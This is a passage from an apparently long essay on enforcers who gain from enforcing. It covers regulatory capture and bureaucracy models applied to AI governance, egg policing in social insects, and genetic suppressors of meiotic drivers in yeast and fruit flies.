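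Heavy fines backfire because they drive out peer-punishers, who would have punished the people the authority was bribed to ignore. When Abdallah and colleagues let people both fund the authority and punish free-riders themselves, those who did both made up 96 per cent of the population, even under severe fines. The central authority can therefore be strong, as long as it tolerates other enforcers. For AI, this would favour letting private litigants, journalists and outside auditors act alongside any licensing agency.

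The model may exaggerate how much such enforcers help, because it lets corruptors bribe only the central authority. It also doesn't explain why anyone would want a central authority, since adding central punishment to peer punishment doesn't raise cooperation. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that real institutions may help by pooling many people's views on who deserves punishment, so that individual mistakes cancel out.

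### What the regulated want from a regulator

In all these games, corruption means accepting bribes or breaking one's own rules. Public-choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politicians and officials, deals with influence that may be legal. George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. An industry offers votes and money in return for benefits such as subsidies, limits on new competitors, obstacles to substitute products, or help in fixing prices.

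Suppose a licensing rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and raises the profits of five established firms by $18 million each. Customers lose $100 million a year and the firms gain $90 million, for a net loss of $10 million. But each firm would spend up to $18 million a year to keep the rule, while hardly any customer would spend an hour opposing it to save a dollar. A small group can thus defeat a much larger one that loses more in total, because each member of the small group has far more at stake. Later researchers have measured how well actual licensing fits this theory.

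*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that a regulator needs more detailed knowledge as rules become more prescriptive and the industry more complex, and that firms' expertise is hard to separate from their interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators can be captured without corruption, because they find it hard not to defer to firms that know more than they do. Even under a ban on gifts and lobbying, an AI regulator would still depend on the developers' engineers.

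Stigler's theory does not easily explain rules that industries opposed but failed to stop. In the model Sam Peltzman (1976) presented in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, politicians also have a reason to please consumers, so an industry seldom gets the full monopoly profit. James Q. Wilson (1980), in *The Politics of Regulation*, described how a skilled campaigner or a scandal can rally the public behind rules whose costs fall on a few firms, as with much environmental law. Firms may also see no need for new rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that large technology companies have often used existing regulation to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers to entry.

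### The budget-maximising bureau

Stigler's regulator serves the industry, but William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, described officials who serve their own agency. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, staff, prestige and power tend to grow with it.

Suppose an agency inspects AI systems. The value of an inspection to the legislature starts at $100,000 and falls by $1,000 with each one that year, and every inspection costs the agency $60,000. In thousands of dollars, the marginal value after *Q* inspections is 100 − *Q*. The efficient number of inspections is *Q* = 40, where the marginal value equals the cost of 60. Forty inspections are worth $3.2 million and cost $2.4 million, which leaves a net benefit of $800,000.

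Niskanen's bureau makes the legislature an all-or-nothing offer: a stated number of inspections for a stated budget. The legislature will accept any budget up to the total value of the inspections, which is 100*Q* − *Q*²/2. The agency has to cover its costs of 60*Q*, so it can go on expanding until

100*Q* − *Q*²/2 = 60*Q*

which gives *Q* = 80, twice the efficient number. The budget is now $4.8 million and so is the value of the inspections, so the extra forty have used up the whole net benefit. The last one cost $60,000 and was worth $20,000. Nobody has stolen or wasted anything in the usual sense, since the agency does each inspection at the lowest possible cost.

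With marginal value *a* − *bQ* and constant cost *c*, the efficient output is (*a* − *c*)/*b* and the bureau's output is 2(*a* − *c*)/*b*, as long as *c* is at least half of *a*. If each inspection cost $40,000, the efficient number would be 60, but the agency would stop at 100 instead of 120, because further inspections would have negative value to the legislature and reduce the budget it is willing to grant.

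A regulator can also impose costs that don't appear in its budget. If each inspection costs the developer another $30,000 in staff time and delay, the efficient number of inspections falls from 40 to 10. The agency still carries out 80 inspections unless the developers persuade the legislature to take their costs into account. Stigler worried about this kind of lobbying, but here it would reduce the overproduction that Niskanen warned about.

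Critics have disputed how much bargaining power the bureau has. A legislature that knew the true cost of an inspection could order forty for $2.4 million, and it can use audits, hearings and rival agencies to learn that cost. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found that decisions at the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles competition and consumer protection, tracked the preferences of the congressional subcommittee that oversaw it. They argued that a lack of visible supervision may mean that officials already know what Congress will tolerate.

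Others have questioned whether officials want a large budget, since they can't keep the money. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger (1974), in *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion*, proposed that managers value the part of the budget left over after necessary costs, which they can spend on extra staff or an easier life. In the example, this slack is 40*Q* − *Q*²/2, which is greatest at *Q* = 40. The agency would then do the efficient number of inspections but charge $3.2 million for work that costs $2.4 million. Niskanen later accepted that this discretionary budget better describes what bureaus pursue.

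An agency may care more about its reputation than about expansion or slack. In *Reputation and Power*, Daniel Carpenter (2010) explained the influence of the US Food and Drug Administration largely by its standing with scientists, doctors, companies and politicians. Such an agency might refuse new duties that it expects to do badly, however much money came with them. It might also be too cautious, because people notice a disaster that follows an approval more readily than the benefits lost to a delay. Expansion, slack and caution need different remedies, and Niskanen's formula predicts only expansion.

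### The regulator as a player in models of AI governance

Many models of AI regulation don't give the regulator any interests. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), regulation is a pair of fixed minimum standards, one for the company that builds a general-purpose model and one for the company that adapts it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) lets users and developers change their strategies in response to one another but does not model regulators as an evolving actor. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, reports few attempts to quantify the effects of proposed AI regulations.

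Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, give regulators payoffs in a model of regulatory markets. Under this proposal, a government sets safety targets and AI companies must use licensed private regulators to show that they meet those targets. A private regulator chooses whether to invest in good tests. Investing costs it 1 and gives it a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company. If it doesn't invest, it catches none. Companies see this choice before deciding whether to cut corners.

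The government can pay the regulator in two ways. Under a "bounty", it pays the regulator 1.2 for catching unsafe behaviour. Under a "vigilant" incentive, it pays 1.2 in advance and takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. The table gives the regulator's payoffs under each scheme.

| What the AI companies do | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, no investment | Vigilant, regulator invests | Vigilant, no investment |
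|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Act safely only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty is useless when companies respond to the regulator's choice, as in the bottom row. A regulator that invests deters them, so it catches nobody and loses its investment. Regulators therefore learn not to invest, and companies remain unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, the same regulator gets 0.2 for investing and nothing otherwise, because this incentive pays for deterrence even when nobody is caught.

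The vigilant incentive doesn't always work. If companies have become safe out of habit, a regulator does better by saving its money, and unsafe behaviour can then return. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, a payment of 1.2 is too small to make investment worthwhile. A payment above about 2.8 would be enough, but Bova and colleagues warn that very generous payments also lead to strict regulation where risks are low, which slows companies down for little benefit.

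Their result also depends on the assumptions that the government stands outside the game, wants companies to be safe when the risk justifies it, and can discover what the private regulators missed. These assumptions stop Hurwicz's regress at the government. Apart from the government's payment, a regulator's profit is fixed, so a lenient regulator gains nothing from the companies it oversees. At the values in the table, a company could reverse the result by paying its regulator more than 0.2 not to invest. The government could respond with a larger payment if it knew what the company was offering.

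Later models have added an audience that judges regulators. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers whether to comply with the rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. One version makes the regulators' reputation public, so users can choose to trust a system only when its regulator has a good record. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate. It also reports a finding from earlier work that regulation was effective and development safe only when users based their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. This scrutiny by users is much like the checking in Lee and colleagues' model, and it probably has the same weakness, since users have less reason to keep checking once regulators have behaved well for years.

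*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) varies the regulator's own payoffs. More regulators act when they benefit more from regulating or when inaction damages their reputation more, and fewer act when regulating costs more. These results mostly restate the payoffs the modellers chose. More surprisingly, the share of regulators who act doesn't change when the market return rises. In Stigler's theory it should change, because a more profitable industry has more to offer its regulator and more to lose from strict rules.

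It is harder to use payoffs of this kind to study whether an AI regulator would entrench itself. In Bova and colleagues' table, a regulator gains nothing by keeping newcomers out, widening its remit or becoming impossible to replace. Modelers would have to add those rewards to the regulator's payoff before a model could predict excessive restriction, and they would need evidence about real agencies to estimate the size of the rewards.

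## Experiments and comparisons on policing in insect colonies

Ratnieks and Visscher discovered honeybee policing in 1989 by moving eggs laid by workers in queenless colonies into colonies with a queen, and comparing their fate with that of male eggs laid by queens. The honeybee became the standard case of policing by insects that do not reproduce, because so few of its workers lay eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, put the share at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent in a colony with a queen, or 5 to 50 workers in a large colony of 50,000 bees. Nearly all the workers that might eat an egg therefore have no eggs of their own that would compete with it. They may still gain as relatives of the queen's sons, since honeybee queens mate with many males, but not as competitors.

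Some biologists proposed that the workers were only removing eggs that would never hatch. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject this because honeybee workers leave dead queen-laid eggs alone. Colonies that lose their queen also usually rear a large batch of workers' sons before they die out, which shows that worker-laid eggs are generally viable.

The experiment shows that workers can tell the two kinds of egg apart and treat them differently. It is weaker evidence of how much policing happens in an ordinary nest, because the experimenters supplied the eggs. Later researchers therefore watched colonies in which workers laid eggs without intervention, and in some of these the enforcers were rivals of the workers they policed.

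### Workers that police their rivals

In the ant *Temnothorax unifasciatus*, researchers induced workers to lay eggs by dividing several colonies in two and leaving the queen in one half. In the queenless halves, workers fought and formed a rank order, and several of the highest-ranking ones began to lay. After the researchers reunited the halves, only a few particular workers, and not the queen, attacked the new egg-layers, infrequently and without injuring them. Most of these attackers became fertile when the researchers later removed the queen.

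The researchers also dyed eggs from workers and queens in different colours and put them into colony halves with a queen. The ants did not selectively remove the worker-laid eggs, so this species seems to lack the collective policing found in honeybees. Instead, a few high-ranking workers suppress their rivals, perhaps to improve their own chances of breeding later. This benefit is an inference, because the researchers identified the attackers and found that most later became fertile, but didn't show that attacking led them to breed more. If the inference is right, an enforcer's private reward may come long after the enforcement, and only if the queen disappears.

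Wenseleers and colleagues studied the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris* with minimal interference. They emptied the comb in which the wasps rear males and queens, put it back, and filmed it from below with an infrared camera for 16 hours in each of eight colonies. Workers laid about half of the male eggs. Within 16 hours, 91 per cent of the worker-laid eggs had gone, half of them within 40 minutes of laying, while 96 per cent of the queen's eggs remained. Workers tried to lay 299 times. Other workers attacked during 54 of these attempts and stopped 43, and the queen attacked during 25 and stopped 19.

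Tree wasp queens mostly mate once, so kinship gives the workers no reason to prefer the queen's sons. Wenseleers and colleagues suggested that the attackers wanted the cells, because a nest has few empty ones and a worker that kills an egg gains a place to lay her own. They proposed calling this "corrupt worker policing", by analogy with police officers who abuse their authority for personal gain. But their direct evidence was thin. They had seen the attacker lay an egg shortly before only five of the attacks, four of them in the same colony. They generally did not know whether the other attackers laid eggs, and they called for further work to test the idea.

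Zanette and colleagues numbered every bee in ten colonies of the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* and recorded egg-laying and egg-eating for a total of 133.5 hours. They observed the colonies late in their life cycle, when the queen lays almost nothing but male eggs and workers compete with her.

| Class of bee | Eggs laid per colony per hour | Worker-laid eggs eaten per colony per hour | Share of all eggs eaten |
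|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1.18 | 1.41 | 49.3% |
| Workers seen laying | 2.62 | 0.79 | 27.6% |
| Workers not seen laying | none seen | 0.66 | 23.1% |

Workers laid 69 per cent of the eggs in this phase, but only about 7 per cent of their eggs escaped being eaten. If worker-laid and queen-laid eggs otherwise survived equally well, workers should have been the mothers of 13 per cent of the males. Genetic tests showed that they were the mothers of 10 per cent of male larvae and 9 per cent of adult males. Egg-eating can therefore explain almost all of the shortage of workers' sons.

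The third row of the table does not describe neutral enforcers. Zanette and colleagues dissected 105 of the workers that they had not seen laying, and found that 41 had active ovaries and may have laid unobserved. Active ovaries were also much more common among workers seen eating eggs (17 of 22) than among those not seen eating any (36 of 96). Laying workers each ate 0.36 eggs an hour, against 0.14 for the others, but with so few bees this difference could be due to chance. Laying workers were also more persistent, eating eggs that were 25 minutes old on average, against 8 minutes for the other workers.

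Five of the 22 egg-eaters had inactive ovaries. Zanette and colleagues suggest that these bees were preparing to lay later. They may be right, but they did not test this, and a theory of selfish policing would be hard to refute if both active and inactive ovaries counted as evidence for it. Their evidence against other explanations is stronger. In an incubator, 61 per cent of the queens' male eggs and 58 per cent of the workers' hatched, so the bees were not clearing out bad eggs. An earlier experiment had found that worker reproduction in this species does the colony little or no harm, which makes it unlikely that policing evolved to save the colony's resources.

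They also tested how the bees recognise a worker's egg. Bumblebees lay several eggs together in a wax cell, so the experimenters swapped eggs between queen-built and worker-built cells and put 91 of these cells into other colonies. Workers destroyed all 24 worker-built cells that held worker-laid eggs, and between 67 and 83 per cent of the cells in which either the wax or the eggs came from a queen. Those rates are high partly because handling alone provokes the bees. When the experimenters emptied another 27 cells, refilled them with the same eggs and returned them to their own colonies, the bees destroyed 9. A mark from the queen, probably chemical, seems to partly protect the eggs whether it is on the wax or on the eggs themselves.

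Rivalry between workers doesn't always secure the queen's position, even among bumblebees. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that workers are the mothers of most males in that species.

### Queens as enforcers

A queen gains in relatedness from policing no matter how many times she has mated, and she is exempt from the rule she enforces. In the bumblebee colonies, queens ate about half of the eggs that were eaten, roughly as many as all the workers combined.

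Wenseleers and colleagues showed that both queens and workers police in the tree wasp, but they studied too few nests to determine which does more. The queen's share of the egg-eating averaged 49 per cent when they weighted colonies equally but was 30 per cent when they pooled all the eggs, because two colonies contained 182 of the 237 worker-laid eggs and workers did most of the policing in those two. The queen's share ranged from none to all across colonies, and the 49 per cent average is compatible with anything from about a quarter to three-quarters.

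A queen can police only a colony small enough for her to patrol. The tree wasp nests held between 37 and 184 workers, and bumblebee colonies usually have 100 to 300. Wenseleers and colleagues note that nobody has found queen policing in species with much larger colonies, such as the common wasp, with up to 3,000 workers, or the honeybee. In those species, the queen keeps her near-monopoly on reproduction only because workers enforce it. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that, across 48 species of ants, bees and wasps, queens police more often where workers are more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's. In such species, the queen can rely least on kinship to make workers police for her.

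The queen is the most self-interested enforcer in the colony and the one that the rest have most reason to overthrow. Workers can sometimes remove a queen who polices them. Bumblebee workers occasionally kill their mother, which Ratnieks and Wenseleers interpret as a way to escape her policing. In *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011) found a healthy queen in only 11 of the 23 nests they collected of the Saxon wasp, a close relative of the tree wasp. They thought workers might have killed the other queens, as commonly happens in this group of wasps.

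### Does relatedness predict where workers police?

According to Olejarz and colleagues, biologists have found worker policing in every species studied whose queens mate with several males, and in about 20 per cent of species whose queens mate once. This seems to support the idea that workers police because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. But Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, suspected that the pattern partly reflected which species biologists had chosen to study. They also noted that many of the examples were closely related species, including four honeybees, and species that inherited policing from a shared ancestor are not independent evidence.

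Hammond and Keller gathered genetic data on 16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps. For each species, they compared the share of males that were workers' sons with the difference between workers' relatedness to those males and to the queen's sons. To allow for common ancestry, they analysed the changes between branches of the family tree instead of treating the 50 species as independent. If relatedness governed the outcome, workers' sons should have been common where workers were closely related to them. They found no significant association, and the trend was slightly opposite to the prediction. In 43 of the species, relatedness alone would have favoured workers rearing their own and one another's sons, yet in 30 of these fewer than a tenth of the males were workers' sons. They concluded that the harm worker reproduction does to a colony's efficiency must be an important reason for policing.

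Two years later, Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks published a comparison of 90 species that reached the opposite conclusion about relatedness. As Ratnieks and Wenseleers summarise it, workers' sons made up 0.14 per cent of adult males in species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14 per cent in species where the reverse is true. In the 48 species with data on policing, workers also policed more often in the first group. Both results held after a correction for common ancestry.

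The small number of contrasting species explains part of the disagreement. Only seven of Hammond and Keller's 50 species fell outside the group in which relatedness favoured workers' sons, and several of those seven were honeybees. When they classified species only by which males were closer kin to the workers, they had three independent comparisons between species. Their more sensitive analysis had a better than 60 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Their failure to find a relationship is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

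The two studies also measured different things. Hammond and Keller counted workers' sons, whereas Wenseleers and Ratnieks examined both policing itself and its apparent result. Such sons can be scarce because other insects in the colony eat the workers' eggs or because workers seldom lay any. If something other than policing discourages laying in many species whose queens mate once, counting sons will miss a real difference in policing.

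Their findings differ less than their conclusions. Even in the larger study, workers' sons were only 14 per cent of males where relatedness favoured them, so queens produced the great majority, as Hammond and Keller had stressed. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that relatedness leaves much of the variation between species unexplained. Relatedness seems to affect how many sons workers rear, but something else keeps the number low in almost all species.

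Hammond and Keller inferred that the other factor was colony efficiency by ruling out relatedness, but they did not measure efficiency in their 50 species. Selfish policing would also occur in species whose queens mate once and keep workers' sons scarce there, so their result can't show that the enforcers serve the colony.

Comparisons between species are also weak because groups with different mating habits may differ in many other ways, an objection Bonckaert and colleagues raise against the larger study. A better test uses one species in which some queens mate once and others several times. An earlier study of the Saxon wasp had reported that workers policed only in colonies whose queens had mated with several males, and it was the only within-species comparison that fitted the theory. When Bonckaert and colleagues repeated the test on their 11 Danish colonies with queens, they found no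 relationship between the workers' relatedness and their share of the sons. That share did vary with the stage of the season and with where the males grew up. On average, workers' sons were 57 per cent of the males in small cells and 10 per cent of those in large ones. Workers probably couldn't tell from each other's body odours how many males their queen had mated with, so they may have had no means of adjusting their behaviour.

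Eleven colonies are too few to rule out a small effect, and the earlier study may have been right about its own population. Still, the evidence for an effect of relatedness now comes mainly from differences between species. Wenseleers co-wrote the repeat study, so the negative result can't be attributed to rival researchers.

### Policing in a clonal ant

In the ant *Platythyrea punctata*, a worker's unfertilised eggs develop into females that carry her genes. A colony descended from one such worker is a clone, so an egg has the same genes whichever ant laid it. Yet Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues note in their survey of policing, *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (2004), that workers of this species attack or kill nestmates that lay eggs.

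If a *Platythyrea* colony is a single clone, a worker has no closer relatives to favour and gains nothing genetically by replacing another worker's egg with her own, so she has no selfish reason to police. Policing most likely benefits her by making the colony more productive. Egg-layers in this group of ants do less work than other workers, and a colony with too many of them will be short of labour. *Platythyrea* is thus the closest example in this literature of an enforcer whose interest coincides with the group's, although an observer could easily mistake the attacks for the rivalry seen in *Temnothorax*.

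### Why policing began, why it lasts and what it does

Selfish policing could be older than policing based on kinship. In *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues compared 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants and concluded that queens originally mated with one male in all eight lineages they examined. Workers in those early colonies had no kinship reason to police, so any policing they did must have had some other advantage. Zanette and colleagues argue from their bumblebees that workers policed because they were competing to lay eggs, and that kinship began to favour policing only after some queens started mating with more than one male.

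This history is plausible but reconstructed from living species. The bumblebee's policing may have arisen separately from the honeybee's. Hammond and Keller also think worker policing came first among wasps of the hornet and yellowjacket family, since hornet workers police even though their queens mate once. But they attribute this policing to efficiency. Even if selfish policing arose early, that would not mean it gave rise to insect colonies. Ratnieks and Wenseleers think the elaborate coercion seen today probably evolved after colonies did.

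Competition between laying workers may have started policing in the honeybee's ancestors, but it can hardly sustain policing now that almost no workers lay. Kinship can still sustain it, and so can any gain in output. A behaviour can therefore outlast the private advantage that first favoured it if another advantage takes over. An institution might change in the same way. For example, established practitioners might set up a licensing board to keep out rivals, but the board could later come to depend on its record of preventing accidents. Its founders' motives would then explain little about why it survives.

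The effect of policing on the colony also has to be measured separately. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee and found that fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing destroys those eggs more effectively. In colonies with a queen, workers were more likely to lay in species where they were more closely related to one another, because policing there was weaker. Restraint among honeybee workers depends heavily on enforcement, since about 40 per cent of them lay when the colony has no queen, compared with at most 0.1 per cent when she is present.

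Fewer laying workers should mean more labour for the colony, and some colonies do produce less when workers lay freely. Wenseleers and colleagues cite studies of three wasp species in which queenless colonies with laying workers produced 50, 74 and 75 per cent as much as colonies of the same size with a queen. The queenless colonies had lost their queen as well as her policing, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of policing. In *Polistes chinensis*, the species with the 75 per cent figure, workers that police also lay eggs themselves. A worker of this species can remove a rival's egg for her own advantage and still spare the colony some of the loss.

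In the bumblebee, worker reproduction seems to do the colony little harm, so selfish policing may hardly benefit the colony. Workers still eat one another's eggs because their private gain does not depend on the colony's. The colony's benefit from selfish policing thus depends on how much damage the suppressed behaviour would have done. Researchers cannot work out that damage from why the enforcers police, nor can they tell from a benefit to the colony whether the enforcers would stop if it disappeared.

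## Genetic studies of suppressors that gain from suppressing

Geneticists can measure a suppressor's gain directly, by counting how many offspring inherit it beyond the half expected under fair inheritance, whereas biologists studying insects usually have to infer what an enforcer gains. The clearest example comes from the fission yeast *Schizosaccharomyces pombe*.

### A suppressor that saves only its own carriers

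When two yeast cells mate, the resulting cell divides by meiosis into four spores inside a sac. The driver *wtf13* makes two proteins from overlapping parts of the same gene. One is a poison that spreads through the sac and can kill all four spores. The other is an antidote that stays concentrated in the two spores that inherit *wtf13*, so the two without the gene usually die.

In *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry*, Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders (2018) first put *wtf13* on one copy of a chromosome in a related strain that had no working suppressor. Of the surviving spores, 97 per cent inherited it. When they added a dye that enters only dead cells, 86 per cent of the 58 stained sacs held two dead spores and two living ones.

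They then looked for a similar gene that makes only an antidote. The best candidate, *wtf18*, did not stop the killing. But some of their laboratory stocks carried a slightly different version, *wtf18-2*, whose last section is identical to that of *wtf13*. When they put *wtf18-2* at the same position on the opposite chromosome, fertility returned to normal and each gene reached about half the spores. Every spore in this cross inherits one gene or the other, so each has an antidote.

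That cross could not show whether *wtf18-2* protects all spores or only those that inherit it. In the next cross, Bravo Núñez and colleagues left both genes in their natural positions on one chromosome and deleted both from the other. Some spores inherit neither gene, and they survive only if the suppressor's antidote protects spores that lack the suppressor.

The two genes are loosely linked and separate in about 28 per cent of spores, so most spores inherit both or neither. The expected numbers in the table are calculated from this rate and the 87 per cent transmission of *wtf13* in the same strain without the suppressor.

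| Genes in the surviving spore | Observed | Expected if *wtf18-2* saves every spore | Expected if it saves only its carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and suppressor | 213 | 146 | 211 |
| Driver only | 82 | 57 | 82 |
| Suppressor only | 85 | 57 | 82 |
| Neither | 26 | 146 | 31 |

The ratio between the first two rows has to fit, because the 28 per cent comes from those same spores. The last two rows are a real test, and they fit only if the suppressor saves its own carriers. Spores with neither gene died about as often as they would have without *wtf18-2*.

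In this cross, the driver was in 72.7 per cent of the survivors and the suppressor in 73.4 per cent. The suppressor reduces the driver's share by letting more spores without the driver survive. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 spores, 500 inherit *wtf13* and survive. Without suppression, about 75 of the other 500 also survive, so the driver is in 87 per cent of the survivors. With suppression, the survivors without the driver are the 140 spores that inherit only *wtf18-2* and about 54 of the 360 that inherit neither gene. The driver is still in 500 living spores, but they are now only 72 per cent of the 694 survivors.

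Part of the suppressor's 73.4 per cent comes from its position. Any gene that close to the driver would benefit from the killing, and one with no antidote would reach about 66 per cent. But suppression still raises the number of living spores with *wtf18-2* by nearly a third, from about 381 to 500 per thousand. The parent also benefits, because its surviving spores increase by about a fifth. Bravo Núñez and colleagues found the same pattern when they put versions of the two genes on independent positions, where linkage could not help the suppressor.

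The unlinked suppressor in Veller's model could not increase its own transmission, but *wtf18-2* can because its antidote works separately in each spore, after the genes have segregated. A suppressor can therefore itself gain a lot from suppression without being next to the gene it opposes.

*wtf18-2* has an advantage only while the *wtf13* poison is killing other spores. In a cross without *wtf13*, *wtf18-2* reached about half the spores, as expected for a gene with no advantage. It resembles a security company that protects only its subscribers and would lose its advantage if burglary stopped. If *wtf18-2* spread until every spore had it, *wtf13* would kill none of them and neither gene would have an advantage.

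Nobody has observed this in nature. *wtf18-2* arose by chance in a laboratory, probably when the cell copied part of *wtf13* over *wtf18*. Wild fission yeast may seldom mate with other strains. In *Evolutionary Modes of wtf Meiotic Driver Genes in Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, Xu, Suo and colleagues (2024) count eight antidote-only genes in the species' reference genome, and such genes can suppress closely related drivers. But some may be former drivers that lost their poison. Once every individual has a driver, a version without the poison suffers no disadvantage, so an antidote-only gene can become common even if suppressing drivers never helped it spread.

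### Suppressors that gain through the whole organism

In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, the driver *Dox* sits on the X chromosome and disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80 per cent of an affected male's offspring are daughters. A gene on another chromosome, *Nmy*, makes small RNA molecules that silence *Dox*. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes *Nmy* as a modified copy of *Dox*, so this suppressor, like *wtf18-2*, derives partly from the driver it suppresses.

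But *Nmy* rescues sperm whether or not they carry it. Half the sperm carry it with or without suppression, so it gains only if suppression helps the male. He may have more working sperm, or he may produce sons when a surplus of daughters has made sons valuable. *The suppression of a selfish genetic element increases a male's mating success* (Lyth, Betancourt and colleagues, 2023) reports a further benefit in another fly. A suppressor of this kind does not gain from the deaths of offspring that lack it.

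Some suppression may come from the ordinary machinery of cell division. Hanlon and Hawley (2023), in *B chromosomes reveal a female meiotic drive suppression system in Drosophila melanogaster*, tracked the inheritance of B chromosomes, extra chromosomes that the fly doesn't need. Normal females passed on 52 per cent of their B chromosomes, close to the half expected by chance. Females with a particular rearranged chromosome and only one working copy of the gene *matrimony* passed on 64 per cent, or 69 per cent after the researchers crossed them with another stock. Restoring the missing *matrimony* activity reduced transmission to about 54 per cent.

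*Matrimony* helps chromosomes separate properly in the egg, and Hanlon and Hawley propose that it also serves to suppress drive. Their experiment shows that B chromosomes gain when this machinery is impaired, but not that selection ever favoured *matrimony* for holding them back. An organism needs orderly cell division anyway, and fair transmission may be a by-product of it.

### A survey of Segregation Distorter

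Segregation Distorter is a group of genes on the second chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster*. It kills sperm that carry many copies of a repeated DNA sequence called *Responder*, and males with one copy of Segregation Distorter pass it to nearly all their offspring. Yet it stays rare, at 1 to 5 per cent in most populations, according to *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations* (Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues, 2009).

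Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, used 90 inbred strains from North Carolina to test whether the driver is rare because flies have lost its target sequence, *Responder*, or because they carry suppressors. Only two strains appeared to have too few copies of *Responder* for the driver to work, so loss of the target could not explain the driver's rarity.

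To look for suppressors, Chang and colleagues crossed each strain with flies that carried a strong version of the driver. They did this in both directions, so that one set of sons had the strain's own X chromosome and the other had an X without suppressors. The driver reaches all of a son's offspring if nothing opposes it and half if suppression is complete. They counted a strain as having a suppressor if the driver reached less than 90 per cent of the offspring.

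By this measure, 74 of the 88 strains with a sensitive target (84 per cent) carried suppressors. (The paper's abstract gives a lower count, 52 of 90.) In 51 strains, drive was weak even without the strain's own X, which suggests suppressors on chromosomes other than X and Y or, in some cases, a less sensitive target. Another comparison showed suppressors on the X in 46 strains, many of which also had suppressors on the other chromosomes. There was no sign of suppressors on the Y.

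X-linked suppressors may look especially common because they are easier to find. A male has only one X, so a suppressor on it takes effect even if it is recessive, which would also help selection spread it.

The researchers traced one strong X-linked suppressor to a region containing 88 genes. Males with the driver and this suppressor had 225 offspring on average, against 104 for males with the driver alone. The X chromosome is inherited independently of the driver's chromosome, so the suppressor still reaches about half of a male's offspring, but he has more than twice as many. The suppressor therefore gains through the male's fertility, as with *Nmy*.

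Chang and colleagues infer that Segregation Distorter stays rare in the United States because suppression is widespread and the driver harms its carriers. The suppressors are also spread over several chromosomes, as one would expect from a parliament of genes. The evidence that suppressors are common is strong, but the reason they became common is less certain. Earlier work found many suppressors in a Texas population without the driver, and disrupting any of many genes can change how strongly the driver acts. Some suppressors may therefore have spread for other reasons before the driver arrived. The survey also used only one version of the driver, and a strain that resists that version might not resist others.

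### Drivers that have escaped suppression

Suppression can follow a new driver quickly. Over two decades, a driver called *Paris* spread through *Drosophila simulans* from south-east Africa to Egypt, and suppressors reached each population within a few years. But *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes other drivers that seem to have gone unsuppressed for very long periods. One is the *t*-haplotype of house mice, which a male with one copy passes to at least 90 per cent of his offspring.

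Their main case is the "sex-ratio" X chromosome of another fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Males that carry it father only daughters. It belongs to a set of chromosome rearrangements more than a million years old. Its frequency falls from about 30 per cent of X chromosomes near the US-Mexico border to zero in Canada, a pattern that has hardly changed since the 1930s.

Price and colleagues consider five reasons why no suppressor has appeared:

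- Researchers may have missed it, but large studies in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s should have found one.
- The driver may do too little harm for suppression to be worthwhile, yet it can drive laboratory populations to extinction by leaving them without males.
- The species may be unusually bad at suppressing drivers, except that one of its subspecies has completely suppressed a younger one.
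- The right mutation may never have occurred, which is hard to believe of a species with enormous populations and many generations a year.
- The driver may have become nearly impossible to suppress.

Price and colleagues take the last possibility most seriously. The rearrangements prevent the driving chromosome from exchanging segments with ordinary ones, which keeps more than 2,100 genes together. Over a long arms race, the chromosome could have accumulated genes that strengthen drive or disable suppressors. A suppressor that stopped working would be lost if it did any harm, and a new one would have to overcome all these defences at once. They admit one difficulty with this account, which is that defences against suppressors that no longer exist should decay, or lose out to simpler versions of the driver.

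Something else must stop the driver from taking over. Females often mate with several males, and a male with the driver produces fewer sperm, so he fathers fewer offspring when his sperm compete with another male's. Repeated mating is more common in the north, where the driver is rare. Females with two copies of the driver also have fewer than half as many offspring as those with one or none. Models suggest that repeated mating alone cannot hold the driver at a stable level, but that it might when combined with the lower fertility of these females.

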